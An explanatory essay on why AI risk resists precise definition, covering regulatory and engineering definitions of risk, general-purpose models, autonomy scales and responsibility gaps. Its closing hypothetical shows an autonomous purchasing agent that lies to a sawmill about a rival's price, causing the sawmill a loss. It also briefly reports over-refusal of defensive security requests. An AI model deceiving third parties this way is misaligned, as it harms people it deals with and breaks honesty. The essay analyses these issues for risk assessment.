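# Why AI risk is hard to define precisely

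## What a precise definition of risk requires

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes or worsens harm. These harms range from wrong diagnoses, biased court decisions, fraud and cyberattacks to human extinction. Much of the current concern is about general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Some of the risks the report covers have already led to documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. The European Union regulates AI systems according to how risky they are, so a company's legal duties can depend on how "risk" is defined.

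Specialists have never agreed on how to define risk, even outside AI. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main scholarly body, set up a committee in its early days to define the word. After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author define risk in their own way and explain the definition clearly. In a later glossary, the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) conceded that agreement on one unified set of definitions "is not realistic" and listed seven definitions of risk.

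### Three official definitions

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk by two things taken together: how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The Act's wording comes almost unchanged from product safety, where it appears in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. This guide, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives guidance on safety to people drafting technical standards.

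The two texts differ over harm. Guide 51 limits it to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. Article 3 does not define harm, but its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and property damage. Suppose a hiring program turns down women more often than equally qualified men. Such discrimination is a central concern of the AI Act, but it does not clearly count as harm under Guide 51 because it causes no physical injury or property damage. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it carries any risk.

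ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to a note in the standard, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*, this effect can be positive, negative or both. The objectives are those of whichever organisation applies the standard, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts with the Act's concern for the health, safety and rights of individuals. A company focused on its own objectives can deal with a dangerous product by buying insurance, which protects the company but does not prevent the injury. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) therefore borrow the steps of their process from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, and leave out measures such as risk transfer that do not themselves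 reduce harm.

The harm-based definition is the better starting point for most questions about AI safety, but it is incomplete. "The probability of harm" is undefined until someone specifies which harm and how it would come about.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, supplied the missing part. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set:

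R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A road bridge shows how this works. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overloaded lorry cracks the deck | 1 in 50 | €200,000 | €4,000 |
| A ship strikes a pier | 1 in 2,000 | €10 million | €5,000 |
| A flood undermines the foundations and the span falls | 1 in 50,000 | €200 million | €4,000 |
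| Anything else | ? | ? | ? |

The last column shows what engineers call the expected value, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, expresses in euros per year. By that measure the lorry and the flood are equal, even though the lorry would make some repairs necessary and the flood would bring down the bridge. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence for this reason, and preferred "probability and consequence". They add up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario. The bridge then has a 0.002% chance per year of a loss of at least €200 million, a 0.052% chance of at least €10 million, and a 2.052% chance of at least €200,000. Plotting these figures gives a "risk curve", which keeps the rare catastrophe visible. The damage need not be a single number, so deaths and injuries can have their own scale.

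The bottom row of the table responds to an old criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents. Critics said that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so the real danger lies in what the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed about the list but denied that this counted against reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a category called "other" for every scenario that nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability as for any listed scenario. The estimate can always start from the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, because anything that had would already be on the list.

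Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns that observation into a number. Suppose similar bridges have stood for a combined 10,000 years without a failure from an unlisted cause. An analyst who began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible could then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 per year. This estimate depends on the other bridges being enough like this one. It also fills only half of the missing row, because years without a failure give evidence about how often unlisted events occur but almost none about how bad one would be.

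The Society for Risk Analysis glossary treats the triplet as one way to describe risk and distinguishes any such description from the risk itself. Whether the triplets are the risk itself or only describe it, they show what an analyst has to specify. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the scheme to AI by including events that AI causes or exacerbates. To say that AI made a fraud worse, an analyst also needs some idea of how the fraud would have gone without it.

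### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. A hazard is only a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone but a much greater risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat than to a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

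Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, consider the AI Act's definition not detailed enough for assessing or reducing risk. Borrowing from the study of natural disasters, they divide risk further into hazard, exposure (who or what the hazard could reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would affect them). If any of the three is absent, there is no risk. In the bridge example, the flood is the hazard, the people on the deck are exposed to it, and their vulnerability depends partly on whether rescue boats are nearby. Even if engineers can't stop the flood, the police can bring human exposure close to zero by closing the road.

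The component of risk that matters most varies between AI products. For a program that examines skin for cancer, the main concern is the hazard, because a missed tumour can kill. A system that recommends videos does little damage to any one viewer but reaches enormous numbers of them, so the main concern is exposure. Robots that keep older people or children company seldom injure anyone and work in small settings, so the main concern is the users' vulnerability. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds a fourth component, response, which covers preventive and other measures that make harm less likely.

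A precise definition of risk requires someone to name the hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe), reports that it is unclear which hazardous events an assessor of the most advanced AI should identify. Engineers accept that giving a system the wrong goal is a hazard, but the paper asks whether this is true of every system or only of a superintelligent one that is deliberately scheming.

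### Which object carries the risk

An analyst also has to specify what poses the risk. In AI the choice is usually between a model and a system. The model is the trained network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory and safeguards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which collects official definitions, quotes the AI Act's position that models are "essential components" of AI systems but are not systems on their own. The same model can be used in a homework helper and in a program that pays a company's invoices, but the people exposed to risk, and what they could lose, are quite different in each case.

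The Act's definition of an AI system refers to autonomy and adaptiveness, two properties that make such systems hard to assess. Article 3 describes a machine-based system whose designers give it some degree of autonomy, which can differ from one system to another, and which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human direction. Adaptiveness is a system's capacity to change its behaviour through use after release. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so software that never changes after release can still count as an AI system.

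### What a good set of categories needs

Analysts always group scenarios to some extent. A row such as "a ship strikes a pier" covers many collisions, by large ships and small ones, and Kaplan and Garrick noted that their own scenarios were categories. The quality of a risk list therefore depends on the quality of its taxonomy, the scheme that sorts the possibilities into groups.

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) says that the categories in a classification scheme should cover every case without overlapping, and should be clear enough that different people sort the same case in the same way. They should also be useful and generally accepted. Many lists of computer attacks failed these tests. For example, some listed viruses separately from logic bombs (hidden code that runs when a set condition is met), although a virus can contain a logic bomb.

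Howard and Longstaff also took the "other" boxes in one earlier taxonomy as a sign that it might not be exhaustive. This seems to contradict Kaplan and Garrick, for whom an "other" category completes the list. Both views are right, because an "other" box makes a list logically complete but doesn't help anyone work out which accidents to prevent.

When a technology changes quickly, the categories used to define its risks also have to last. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a survey of terms by the legal research institute LawAI, gives an example of a category that did not. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined by a speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Because ordinary computers kept getting faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

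Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short in some way. A flawed list of AI risks is weak evidence that AI is a special case, since lists of computer attacks had the same flaws in the 1990s.

### The argument, and three conclusions it might support

The case against a precise definition of AI risk runs as follows.

1. To define a risk precisely, one must name a system and give a complete set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence.
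2. General-purpose AI has no fixed purpose, so the list of scenarios stays open.
3. It acts with some autonomy, which blurs the causes of harm and makes its actions hard to foresee.
4. It can change after release, so every entry on the list goes out of date.
5. Nobody knows how capable it is or could become, so severity has no agreed upper bound.
6. Therefore nobody can define AI risk precisely.

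The opening premise is stricter than its source. Kaplan wanted a complete set of triplets, but he explained "complete" as all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones", and the "other" category covered the rest. But his method depends heavily on the system's purpose. He wrote that the first job in any assessment is to describe very clearly the "as planned" scenario, in which everything goes right. For a bridge, that scenario is simply that traffic crosses and the bridge stays up. Under Guide 51, assessors likewise identify the users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse before they look for hazards. A system that can draft contracts, write software and give medical advice has no single "as planned" scenario.

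The conclusion that nobody can define AI risk precisely is also ambiguous. It might mean that the risk is hard to estimate, that nobody can list all its forms, or that the term has no clear meaning. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary has separate entries for uncertainty and ambiguity. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, either about the true size of a quantity or about what an activity will lead to. Uncertainty about what an activity will lead to becomes risk only when there is something to lose. Ambiguity means having more than one meaning. Difficulty in estimating AI risk is a case of uncertainty, and better evidence reduces it. If the problem is an unfinished list of risks, more experience adds items without showing that the list is complete. If the meaning of the term is unclear, more data won't help until people decide what they are talking about.

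The bridge is hard to assess in two of these ways. Engineers have little evidence about floods that come once in 50,000 years, and they cannot prove that their list of failures is complete. Yet everyone understands what it means for the bridge to fall down. People can disagree sharply about the size of a risk and still agree on what the risk is. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have called it perfectly safe to reach in, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very dangerous, because they had different information about the same possible bite.

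So the term "AI risk" could be clear even if an open list, unpredictable actions, frequent changes and unknown abilities make the risk very hard to estimate and impossible to list in full. To show that the term has no clear meaning, a critic would need cases where people who have all the same facts still cannot agree on what counts as the harm or which system they are discussing. The hiring program is close to such a case, but the assessors could settle the matter by saying whether unfair treatment counts as harm.

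## Systems with no fixed purpose

A syringe pump delivers a set dose of a drug over a set time. To find out how it could hurt someone, engineers can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to go through the ways it might depart from that plan. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) lists some of the prompts used: a flow fails to happen, happens unintentionally, is too large, or carries the wrong substance. For the pump, each prompt points to a hazard, such as an overdose.

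McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, observe that "deviation" works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough for analysts to state what the system is deviating from. A language model, a general-purpose AI that answers in text, has no fixed plan from which to measure deviation, so an invented detail that is welcome in a short story is dangerous in a prescription.

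Risk analysis begins with a product's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses or misuses, so nobody can list every scenario to analyze before release.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) says that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the intended operating environment, and the knowledge and training that users need. All of these are hard to specify for a product with no fixed purpose.

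The second premise is a matter of degree, because even a part with a single function can be hard to analyse before anyone knows where it will be fitted. One of the York engineers advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, drive only the rear wheels, or combine a motor on the rear axle with one for each front wheel. Covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design. Yet the motor's only function was to turn something, whereas people use language models in medicine, finance, programming and education, and for many separate purposes within each field.

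Developers could still do much more to anticipate misuse. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for doing so are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that it persists even though experts broadly agree on what to do. Some of the gaps in today's lists of misuse scenarios therefore come from neglect rather than from the systems' generality.

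### How much an incomplete list can hide

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million sessions a day, and its developer has listed the uses that make up 99.9% of them. The rest are all for one use that nobody thought of.

| Use | Sessions per day | Expected harm per session | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed uses | 9,990,000 | 0.001 units | 9,990 units |
| One unlisted use | 10,000 | 10 units | 100,000 units |

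The developer's list covers nearly every session but leaves out about 91% of the expected harm. A risk assessment based on the list would underestimate that harm by a factor of about eleven, even if every figure in it were correct.

This result depends on the unlisted use being 10,000 times as harmful per session as the listed ones. If it were only as harmful as the others, the list would leave out just 0.1% of the harm. The two rows would show equal total harm if an unlisted session caused about 1 unit, or 1,000 times as much as a listed one. An open list is alarming only if there is reason to think the missing uses could be much worse than the known ones. Deliberate misuse is one such reason, because people who want to cause damage look for the most harmful uses.

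### Before release, after release and in between

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category could in principle cover the missing use, but estimating that category requires a record of how similar systems have operated. Zanotti and colleagues argue that language models lack such a record. They call these models "experimental technologies", the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's term for technologies that have been in operation too little for anyone to readily judge their risks and benefits from experience.

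The main example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It was a modest technical advance, since OpenAI had trained an existing model further for conversation. But it was free and easy to use, and it reached a million users in five days. The model's user base and range of uses grew far faster than its abilities.

Zanotti and colleagues also call language models "multi-hazard systems". The same model can misdiagnose a patient, make a bad stock market forecast, or help someone write malware or disinformation. Other technologies contribute to many of these hazards too, but few contribute to so many at once. An analyst would have to foresee every application to foresee every hazard before release.

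Risk is easier to analyze after release in some ways, because investigators can see who was harmed and how badly. But an investigation deals with the use that went wrong, and the next accident may come from a different one. A hospital that traces a wrong diagnosis to a language model learns very little about the risk of someone using the same model to write malware. Users also find abilities that developers missed, which lead to more uses.

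Zanotti and colleagues see a dilemma in testing a system on a small group before releasing it widely. In a small, controlled trial it is easy to spot problems and step in, but some risks may appear only when a whole society uses the system. A larger trial is more realistic but puts more people at risk.

The dilemma is less severe for rare uses than for harms that depend on scale. In the invented example, one session in 1,000 involves the unlisted use. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 37% chance of including no such session, while a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include at least one. But these figures apply to a trial only if the people in it behave like the general public, and a fraudster is unlikely to volunteer for a monitored trial.

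Even a perfectly representative sample can miss harms that depend on scale. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that realism no longer shows that a video is authentic, because any video could be AI-generated. This happened because everyone knew that such tools were widely available, and a thousand testers making fake videos in private would not have had the same effect.

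Zanotti and colleagues accept that people cannot directly reduce a hazard no one has specified. They suggest giving priority to protecting vulnerable people, keeping language models out of whole areas where errors can be fatal (such as medical diagnosis), and monitoring the models continuously after release. Monitoring works best when harm builds up slowly or comes in many small incidents, as with fraud. It offers much less protection against a use that does most of its damage the first time.

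### Where one system ends and another begins

An analyst also has to decide what belongs to the system and who is responsible for each part. International standards call for organisations to identify their role, for example as the producer of an AI system, its provider or its customer. Ziosi and colleagues find that these roles are less distinct for the most advanced general-purpose AI. Microsoft and Google are each both producer and provider, and a customer who trains a model further becomes something like a producer.

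Suppose a software company buys access to a model, trains it further on medical records and sells it to clinics. One clinic then connects it to the program that issues prescriptions. The original developer may not know that the clinic exists, and the clinic may not know what data the model was trained on. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or to assign responsibility where one company's product connects to another's, and that some risks at these connections therefore go unnoticed. They class this problem, unlike the failure to list misuse, as a challenge to traditional risk management itself.

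The people at risk are also hard to identify. For self-driving cars, one engineering standard can name affected groups as specific as taxi unions and parking enforcers. With a general-purpose model, it can be unclear who will be affected until other companies have built products on it.

### Computers and electricity

Computers and electricity also have more uses than anyone can list, yet societies manage their risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, mentions the comparison with electricity and notes that such industries sometimes have dedicated regulators, along with extensive standards and certification schemes.

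The comparison with electricity defeats the strongest version of the argument from generality, which says that a technology's risk is meaningless if its list of uses is open. Electricity has an open list of uses, and "the risk of electricity" is still meaningful. But AI is harder to assess than electricity, which mostly reaches people through appliances. Engineers can test the "as planned" scenario for an appliance such as a kettle. Computers have traditionally needed a new program for each new purpose, but a user can invent a new use for a language model just by typing a request in ordinary words.

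McDermid and colleagues distinguish two ways a general-purpose model reaches its users. A company can adapt it to a specific job, such as planning voyages for ships, or people can use it directly for whatever they like. The voyage planner is like an appliance, and maritime authorities can assess it as they would other equipment. When people use a chatbot directly, there is no appliance between them and the model, because the product is the general-purpose technology itself.

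### Whether models are risky, or only their uses

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people who argue from generality look for risk in the wrong place. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningful only in a specific context of use. Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the linked page or attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To rule out phishing emails completely, a developer would have to stop the model from writing any emails.

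When Scale Labs studied how a model responded to people defending computer networks, the strongest predictor of refusal was vocabulary. The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse a defensive request if it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the user explained that the work was defensive. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 paper on GPT-5's safety training that teaching a model to refuse bad requests works against openly malicious ones but can fail when users hide their intent. OpenAI therefore shifted its attention from the request to the safety of the answer. That helps when the answer is dangerous in itself, but the harm can also depend on how the answer is used, as with a phishing email whose text can be harmless.

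This example is weaker for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends the messages has access to most of the context. A careful criminal could still split the work between several accounts so that no single session looked suspicious.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They agree that it makes sense to study the models to understand the harm from people relying on wrong legal or medical advice.

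In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. This claim is about where to act, and it can be true even if risk always depends on use. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control the contexts in which strangers will run it. The developer can reduce the risk mainly by changing the model before publishing it, although others may be able to undo some of those changes cheaply.

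Much of the dispute disappears if a model's abilities count as a hazard, which creates risk only when something is exposed to it. The risk then depends on both the model and its use. It can rise when a criminal with the same plan switches to a more capable model, and it can change when the same model moves to a different job.

"The risk of this model" has a clear meaning only if someone specifies how people will use the model. Developers can measure some of a model's abilities in a laboratory, but they have to forecast the mix of uses. Two experts who agree completely about what a model can do may still estimate its risk very differently because they expect different people to use it.

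### Fixing the range of use in advance

If a system's risks are hard to define because its uses are open-ended, a developer could try to limit those uses. Makers of self-driving cars do this with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car might be approved for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets or snow. Engineers then look for hazards within those limits.

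In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf first proposed extending this idea to AI in general. She argued that general-purpose models had made risk assessment "intractable" because nobody had defined the limits of their use. She proposed assessing each intended application separately. Assessors work through combinations of the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could enter, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. In one of her examples, a program that looks for skin cancer may miss cancers in people who are not white because its training data under-represent some groups.

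Khlaaf compares assessing a general-purpose model with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and never a "generic" vehicle. She thinks trying to assess such a model for every conceivable task is the wrong place to start.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, and includes permission as well as physical conditions. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. The method depends on keeping the system inside its approved domain, because all the later safety guarantees lapse once it leaves.

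The simplest way to give a general-purpose model a fixed purpose is to tell it what its job is. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested how well this works on 20 models with publicly available weights. It gave each model 21 narrow jobs and checked whether the model refused requests outside the job, both plain and disguised, while still answering those within it. The models generally did poorly, which the paper's subtitle summarizes as "When Large Language Models Enter the Wrong Chat, Almost Always!" Newer models may keep to their instructions better, but this method still depends on how reliably the model follows them.

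Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, want developers to impose hard limits that hold even when users try to get round them. They could do this through the training data, changes to the trained network, or controls on the finished system's inputs and outputs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes agents that have a fixed set of tasks and only the tools those tasks require. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms and has no access to payments cannot use its tools to empty a bank account, even if a user persuades it to try.

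For systems like the booking agent, the objection largely succeeds. Its developers can write down an intended use, work through the foreseeable misuse and produce a list of scenarios about as good as the one for a bridge. But many of the most popular products are deliberately general-purpose. The same paper classes Claude Code, an AI agent that can edit files, run commands and use the internet, as general-purpose because it supports a wide range of tasks. The UK government's paper warns that restricting an AI's outputs also limits its performance, which may make it uncompetitive. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to leave the list of scenarios open.

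Boundaries are also harder to define in language than on a road. A car's sensors can measure its speed and detect rain, but no instrument can detect where "help with chemistry homework" ends. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts find it increasingly difficult to write operational design domains for complex real-world systems, and proposes deriving them from data instead. This can reveal patterns that experts overlooked, and developers can update the domain as new data arrive, but records of past use are a poor guide to uses that nobody has tried.

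Even a complete set of separate assessments would miss the risk of common mode failures, which McDermid and colleagues warn about. In these failures, several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. Suppose that 1,000 companies build products on one model, and each correctly estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure per year. If the failures are independent, about one product fails in a typical year. If they all come from a single flaw in the shared model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 1,000 products fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but no company would discover the possibility of this catastrophe by examining only its own product. Someone would have to assess the shared model across all of its uses, including those nobody has listed.

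## Systems that choose their own actions

Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, distinguishes automation from autonomy by comparing cruise control with a driverless car. Cruise control automates one task, holding the car's speed, under the supervision of a driver who steers and watches the road, whereas a driverless car can decide when to brake, turn and change lanes without any input from a driver.

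According to Chesterman, people who call an AI system autonomous typically mean only that it makes decisions without further human input. They don't typically mean that it has a mind with wishes of its own, though the word can suggest this. Saying that such a system "chooses" an action means that several actions were open to it and no person picked one.

The third premise of the case against a precise definition is that autonomy makes the causes of harm hard to identify and an AI's actions hard to foresee. How far this is true depends on how autonomous the system is.

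### Levels of autonomy

The car industry uses a six-level scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers that runs from no automation to a car that never needs a driver. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale to AI agents. The last column below applies the adapted levels to an invented agent that buys timber for a furniture maker.

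| Level | Division of work between agent and human | The timber-buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | The agent acts only as a person dictates | Sends the exact order that a buyer typed |
| A.1 Restricted | The agent does one task; a person directly oversees the rest | Compares price lists |
| A.2 Partial | The agent does several tasks; a person stays engaged, ready to take over | Places routine orders while a buyer watches |
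| A.3 Intermediate | The agent does most tasks; a person contributes to critical decisions | Negotiates, but asks before agreeing a price |
| A.4 High | The agent does everything in certain circumstances; a person oversees the rest | Deals with approved suppliers alone |
| A.5 Full | The agent does everything without oversight or control | Runs all purchasing, and nobody can step in |

Autonomy is different from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. An agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, which makes it highly autonomous but not very powerful. Another agent may be able to browse the web and run code but have to consult its user before each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise treat an agent's power to affect its surroundings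 as a separate property, which they call efficacy. A program that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them. Efficacy helps determine how bad a wrong action could be, while autonomy affects the chance that someone stops it in time.

Feng and colleagues use their own five-level scale of autonomy, based on whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, describes several such scales, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. Two companies could therefore both call their agents "highly autonomous" and mean different things.

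Even an agreed scale may not describe how people use a system. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In theory this was a level two car, whose driver must watch the road at all times. Police concluded that the safety driver had most likely been watching a television singing contest for the 20 minutes before the crash. As Chesterman observes, she seems to have acted as though the car were level three, at which a driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over, although Uber's system was not designed to alert her.

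### How long agents work unsupervised

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. Half of these stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that it came partly from users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks.

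A better-known figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that this figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. The test also involved no human interaction or real-world consequences.

Agents have since begun to work alone for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described models that may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains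 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. An agent may therefore be able to work for days but still make poor choices when no computer can check the answer, such as when deciding how to treat a supplier.

### Foreseeability, causation and control

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argued that autonomy could make it hard for courts to hold anyone liable for harm an AI system causes. His main example is C-Path, a program that learned to predict the course of breast cancer from tissue samples. Pathologists suspected that studying the supportive tissue around a tumour alongside the cancer cells might help with the prognosis. C-Path found that the surrounding tissue was a better guide than the cancer cells, which contradicted common sense and prevailing medical opinion.

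Scherer attributes such surprises to differences in how people and computers make decisions. When time is short, people rely on rules of thumb and settle for a solution that is good enough. A computer can search many more possibilities and is not bound by the same rules of thumb, so it may reach an answer that its designers would never have considered. This ability is commercially valuable, so companies build systems to have it. The designers therefore intend their systems to behave unexpectedly, but do not foresee the particular acts.

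If a system that chooses its own actions also learns after release, its behaviour depends partly on experiences that its designers can neither predict nor control. A court might treat those experiences as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that relieves the original actor of liability. The victim could then have nobody to claim against.

Autonomy can also make a system hard to stop because of a malfunction, a security breach, flawed programming or a computer's faster reactions. Scherer distinguishes losing local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from losing general control, when nobody can. If a thief hijacks a delivery drone, its owner loses local control, but general control remains because the thief can still steer it.

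C-Path supports only part of this argument. Its finding was unexpected, but it concerned prognosis, so researchers could check it against patient outcomes. Scherer accepted that surprises had so far been limited in scope, since a chess program that makes a strange move is still only playing chess. An agent that can write to anyone about anything can surprise people in many more ways.

A risk analyst needs categories broad enough to cover an agent's surprising acts, and evidence of how often such acts occur. The analyst doesn't have to foresee the exact act, just as a bridge engineer doesn't have to know which ship will strike a pier. Scherer quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin making a similar point, that some kind of injury is foreseeable whenever a new technology arrives, even if nobody can say how or when.

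### The responsibility gap

Twelve years before Scherer, Matthias reached a stronger conclusion in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that nobody can justly be held responsible for some actions of machines. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't explode in normal use.

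Machines that learn while they work do not fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted this particular wait. The manufacturer might even be able to prove mathematically that the lift will eventually minimise the average wait, but some errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error.

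Human supervision often can't close the responsibility gap. A machine may react too fast for a supervisor to follow, or have information the supervisor lacks. Matthias also considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no senior pathologist. Asking an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose.

The gap is narrower than it first appears. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer could be to blame for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He also notes that society can spread the cost of an accident through taxes and insurance when nobody is at fault. The executive's company might therefore recover its money even if nobody is to blame.

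Assigning blame also requires different knowledge from estimating risk. Matthias argues that knowing 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance is no use for deciding who is responsible when one goes wrong. But a risk analyst wants this kind of figure. An insurer could set a premium for long waits without deciding who was to blame for the one on the 34th floor.

### Three different objections to autonomy

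Chesterman argues that autonomy raises three distinct problems, which people treat as one. With driverless cars, the problem is managing risk. Lawmakers have to adapt rules that assume every car has a driver, but hardly anyone disputes the aim of reducing harm. With autonomous weapons, the problem is whether it is ever moral for a machine to decide to kill. With government algorithms, the problem is legitimacy, because citizens may be entitled to a decision from an accountable official. In a 2018 British tax case, for example, the judge held that the law required a "flesh and blood" officer, not a computer, to make the decision.

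Only the problem of managing risk fits easily into a definition based on probability and severity. Suppose an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would have in its place. Someone who counts deaths would say it had reduced the risk, but someone who thinks no machine should decide who dies would object to every strike, however accurate. Like the assessors of the hiring program, these two could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much harm there is.

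### A purchasing agent misleads a supplier

In most risk assessments, the source of harm makes no choices. Closing a bridge, for example, does not change where a flood goes. But an agent working towards a goal may respond to an obstacle by trying a different route, so a scenario has to include its possible choices.

Harms caused by autonomous agents also do not always fit the usual division into accidents and misuse. "Accident" suggests that something went wrong with the system, and "misuse" suggests that a person meant to do harm. An autonomous agent may choose a harmful way to reach a legitimate goal even when every component works and the user means well.

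Suppose the furniture maker's agent has high autonomy, and a manager tells it to cut the cost of timber by 10%. The agent writes to a sawmill, falsely claiming that a rival has offered timber at €90 per cubic metre. The sawmill lowers its price from €100 to €92 and loses €40,000 on an order of 5,000 cubic metres. Nobody had told the agent either to mislead the sawmill or not to.

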